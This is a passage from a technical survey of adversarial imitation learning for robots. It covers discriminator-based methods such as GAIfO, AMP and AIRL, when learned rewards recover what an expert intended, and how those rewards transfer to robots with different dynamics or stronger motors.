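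Balance depends on forces that poses don't show. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the discriminator features such as momentum and contact forces instead of joint motion. Motion capture doesn't record these, so they computed reference movements by trajectory optimisation. Their humanoid policy withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than AMP's did at the same 80% success rate, and it recovered in about half the time. However, the learner no longer imitates a person or an animal, and someone has to specify what the computed movements should achieve.

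Most of these robots learned to walk or run, but EF-GAIfO's four-legged robot also learned to pick up objects.

### Methods without a discriminator

Non-adversarial methods are strong competitors, and some run on real humanoids. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains a policy for the Atlas R1 humanoid with full-body reference poses that are available only during training. The robot then follows steering commands in the style of the human recordings. The paper avoids adversarial training because such training can be unstable and gives only indirect control over behaviour. For robot arms, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes methods similar to behavioral cloning from observation, some of which infer intermediate targets for the controller in place of the missing actions. In simulation, score-based rewards that replace the discriminator do about as well as AMP when there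 are many clips. Pose-by-pose tracking is usually still better for copying one known clip accurately. A discriminator is more useful when there are many unlabelled clips and the task has to determine which of them the robot should follow.

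## Does the discriminator learn what the expert wanted?

Training with GAIfO produces a policy and a discriminator, and researchers usually keep only the policy. The discriminator would be worth keeping if it had learned what the expert was trying to achieve. For example, after a motor upgrade, a robot could train a new policy on the old discriminator's scores without further demonstrations. A policy can exploit any frozen reward, but the more basic problem here is that the discriminator learned to tell the expert from one particular learner, so its scores depend on that learner too.

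Suppose the expert reaches a fork and goes left and right equally often, while the old learner went left 80% of the time. The best discriminator's reward is 0.49 for left and 1.25 for right, so a new learner trained on these fixed scores would always go right, even though the expert had no preference. If the old learner had preferred right, the new one would always go left.

Once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, $D$ is 1/2 on every transition either of them makes, so the reward is constant. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say this makes GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. They also describe a milder version of the problem late in training, before convergence, when the reward separates the expert from the current policy but may no longer penalise the mistakes of earlier policies. They therefore trained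 their discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, combine discriminators from different stages of training for a similar reason. Both methods make the reward less dependent on any single policy, but it still depends on which mistakes the learner happened to make.

### Removing the learner from the score

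Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, removes most of this dependence. The learner's action probabilities are known, so the discriminator can use them directly:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training changes only $f$. Setting this expression equal to the best possible discriminator for state-action pairs gives

$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

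The second term vanishes once the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. At perfect imitation, $D$ is still 1/2 everywhere, but $f$ varies with the action. It is $-0.11$ for an action the expert takes 90% of the time and $-2.30$ for one it takes 10% of the time. The learner trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, so it maximises $f$ plus a bonus for randomness.

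To compute $D$ for one of the expert's steps, AIRL needs the learner's probability of taking the expert's action. Gangwani and Peng point out that AIRL therefore can't use state-only demonstrations, even if $f$ depends only on the state. I2L applies AIRL to the learner's own best trajectories, so the reward it learns explains those trajectories rather than the expert's.

Even with actions, $f$ is not yet a description of a goal. AIRL assumes an expert that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. For such an expert, $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ is the *advantage* of the action, which measures how good it is compared with the expert's overall prospects in that state. If a wall blocks the direct route, turning left may have a high advantage only because of the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

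$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward for being in a state, and $h$ estimates the future reward from that state. When the environment is deterministic, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $r$ is the true reward and $V$ is the expert's expected total reward from a state onward. The two formulas have the same form, so $g$ can recover $r$ up to a constant.

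Fu and colleagues prove that the discriminator learns what the expert wanted under four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, training must find the optimal $f$, and all states must be *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The last condition fails for a token on a chessboard that must move one square up, down or sideways each turn, because a black square leads only to white ones. Suppose we add 1 to the reward on every black square and subtract $1/\gamma$ on every white square. The discounted loss on each white square cancels the gain on the black square before it, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on where the token starts, and no behaviour could reveal the change. If the token may also stay where it is, all the squares are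 linked and this ambiguity disappears.

With random outcomes, links between states are not enough to identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of an agent with only one action. Chance may link all the states, but watching an agent that has no choices reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that links are sufficient if the actions in every state also produce as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states.

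### Changed mazes and disabled legs

To test whether recovered rewards still work when the environment changes, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, then trained a new policy on it in another. They began with random environments of 16 states, where only state 0 gave a reward. AIRL with a state-only $g$ recovered this reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than acting at random.

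In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The expert went left around a wall, but in the test maze the only way around was on the right. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions led the learner back to the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

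| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on state-only AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| GAIL's old policy, not retrained | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about moving forwards, although the robot scored well below one trained with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is less informative about discriminators, because Fu and colleagues reused GAIL's policy instead of training a new one on its discriminator.

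Restricting the reward to states can also make ordinary imitation worse. On HalfCheetah, with the environment unchanged, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. The difference was much smaller on the other three tasks.

### A learner with stronger motors

GAIfO's discriminator does not receive actions, but its reward may still transfer poorly to different motors because the expert's motors affect which transitions appear in the recordings. Gangwani and colleagues note that the expert's occupancies all depend on its dynamics. A transition has zero occupancy whether the expert avoided it or its motors could not produce it.

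Suppose an expert on a line walks from 0 to a goal at 10 and then stays there. Its motor has a gain of 1, actions cannot exceed 1 in size, and the walk takes ten steps. A learner with a gain of 2 could arrive in five. With a discount of 0.9, the Jensen-Shannon divergences from the expert are:

| Learner | Transitions | Single states |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 per step, arrives after 10 steps | 0 | 0 |
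| Moves 2 per step, arrives after 5 steps | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The learner has to use half its strength to match the expert. The expert never moves from 0 to 2, so the best transition discriminator gives that step a reward of 0. A single-state discriminator penalises the fast learner less, because it stops only at places the expert also visited, but walking slowly still matches the expert best.

If the expert only wanted to arrive soon, this is a poor result. A reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal would explain the expert's walk equally well, and the stronger learner would then arrive in five steps. The recording does not show which reward the expert had.

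### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Two lines of mathematical work describe exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour. Both start from a harmless ambiguity called *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Each step's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $\Phi(s)$, so the total discounted reward changes only by an amount fixed by the starting state.

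Shaping becomes harmful when someone records the shaped reward as a reward for actions. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states and no discounting. An agent in state S presses button $a$ to go to A or button $b$ to go to B, and then returns to S. The original reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. A shaped reward of +1 for pressing $a$, −1 for pressing $b$ and 0 for returning leads to the same behaviour. If the buttons then swap effects, an agent trained on the shaped reward keeps pressing $a$, which now takes it to B, and receives −1 under the original reward each time it leaves.

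A reward on transitions still works after the buttons are swapped. It gives 1 for going from S to A, whichever button leads there, so the learner changes buttons. The shaping terms cancel in any dynamics as long as $s'$ is the state the agent really reached. A state-only reward with potential shaping added therefore still transfers, even though it depends on $s'$. This makes Fu and colleagues' theorem that only state-only rewards can transfer to all dynamics slightly too strong.

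Leaving out actions removes this source of error, but others remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied rewards $R(s,a,s')$ and two standard models of an expert that takes better actions more often. They proved that such an expert's policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and what they call *S′-redistribution*. This is any change to the rewards that preserves each action's expected immediate reward,

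$$\sum_{s'} P_E(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

Transitions the expert cannot make have probability zero, so their rewards can be anything. In the line example, moving from 0 to 2 could be worth 100 or −100, and the expert with the weaker motor would behave the same way.

Random outcomes leave further freedom. Suppose an agent can push a stiff door once or walk away. The expert's push opens the door half the time and otherwise jams it. A stronger learner opens it 90% of the time. Both of the following rewards fit the expert's behaviour:

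| | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 1 | −9 |
| Door jams | 0 | 10 |
| Walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Average for a push by the expert | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for a push by the learner | 0.9 | −7.1 |

With the alternative reward, the stronger learner would walk away from a door it could open easily. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of expected values for the actions whose next-state probabilities have changed, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives those actions exactly those values in the new environment. The result holds only if the reward can depend on the next state. If it can depend only on $s$, or on $s$ and $a$, S′-redistribution is impossible, although some potential shaping usually remains.

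GAIfO would not produce the alternative reward in the table, because it matches frequencies. But matching frequencies can make the learner push less often than the expert. Suppose the expert pushes 80% of the time, so the door opens in 40% of episodes and jams in 40%. A learner that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$ pushes only 73% of the time. Its pushes succeed more often than the expert's, so it walks away more often to bring its overall distribution closer to the expert's.

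Cao, Cohen and Szpruch count the undetermined part for rewards that depend on states and actions. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the expert's randomness bonus. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_E(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes the expert's policy optimal, and no other rewards do. The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch ran a search for the reward in an environment of this size, from six random starting points. The recovered rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward.

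The formula also shows why such a reward may not transfer. It contains $P_E$, so part of the reward describes the expert's environment unless $v$ happens to be the right function. The problem is worse with a state-only recording, because neither $\pi_E$ nor $P_E$ is known.

### Watching the expert in several environments

Recordings from a different environment can supply the missing numbers, though more recordings from the same one cannot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant if the dynamics or the discounts differ enough. In their numerical example, the original expert had a discount of 0.95. When they also used the policy of a second expert with a discount of 0.25, the search consistently recovered the true reward, apart from a constant and small numerical errors.

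In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. After each demonstration, their method picks the environment expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain in the reward. They bound the learner's loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms, the first of which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it.

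They tested this in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 expert trajectories and 20 runs. The table gives the largest loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differed from one another either to a similar degree or very unevenly:

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
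| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioral cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

The most direct evidence on reusing an adversarial reward comes from GAIL. Villin and colleagues trained a new policy on GAIL's reward for each new environment, and these policies did worse than the old behavioral cloning policy did unchanged. The environments were tiny and GAIL had the expert's actions, so the numbers may not carry over to GAIfO on a robot. A transition discriminator should work better than GAIL's if only the effects of the actions are rearranged, but its scores would still depend on the old learner.

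The most useful environments were sometimes those where the expert failed. In a set of 100 random mazes, the method often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. The learner did as well with 20 trajectories from the chosen mazes as with 100 from mazes taken in turn.

Other methods try to remove information about the dynamics from the discriminator. *ADAIL* (2020) adds a second output that predicts physical parameters of the environment, and trains the shared features to make that prediction fail. Luo and colleagues learn features of states and actions that contain as little information about the dynamics as possible. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, their method's rewards agreed better with the true rewards than those of earlier adversarial methods did. This approach can't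 determine the value of a transition that nobody has demonstrated, so it works best when the new environment requires few undemonstrated transitions.

### Copying the movement or reaching the goal

Whether an undetermined reward is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. The reward does need to match those intentions if it is used to find out what the demonstrator wants.

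For a gait, a dance or a style of movement, the goal is the movement itself. A humanoid with motors twice as strong as a person's muscles should still walk like a person, even if it could cover the distance in half as many steps. GAIfO suits these tasks because it gives low reward to state transitions that the expert never made.

The expert's goal matters more when the recorded movement was only a way to reach it. A person may carry boxes one at a time because two are too heavy, but a robot that can lift four should not copy this. If the designer knows the goal, the easiest solution is to write a task reward and use the discriminator only for style, as with the *AMP* robots. Planning with the learned reward, as Han and colleagues do, can't replace a task reward, because the learned reward doesn't show what the expert's movements were for.

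Judging whether the discriminator has learned what the expert wanted is harder when nobody knows why the expert moved as it did. A forklift driver may never exceed walking pace because the motor is worn out or because the driver is watching for people on foot. If the recording contains only the forklift's position, the two cases look identical, but a robot with a stronger motor should speed up only in the first. Recording the same driver in a newer forklift would help tell the cases apart.
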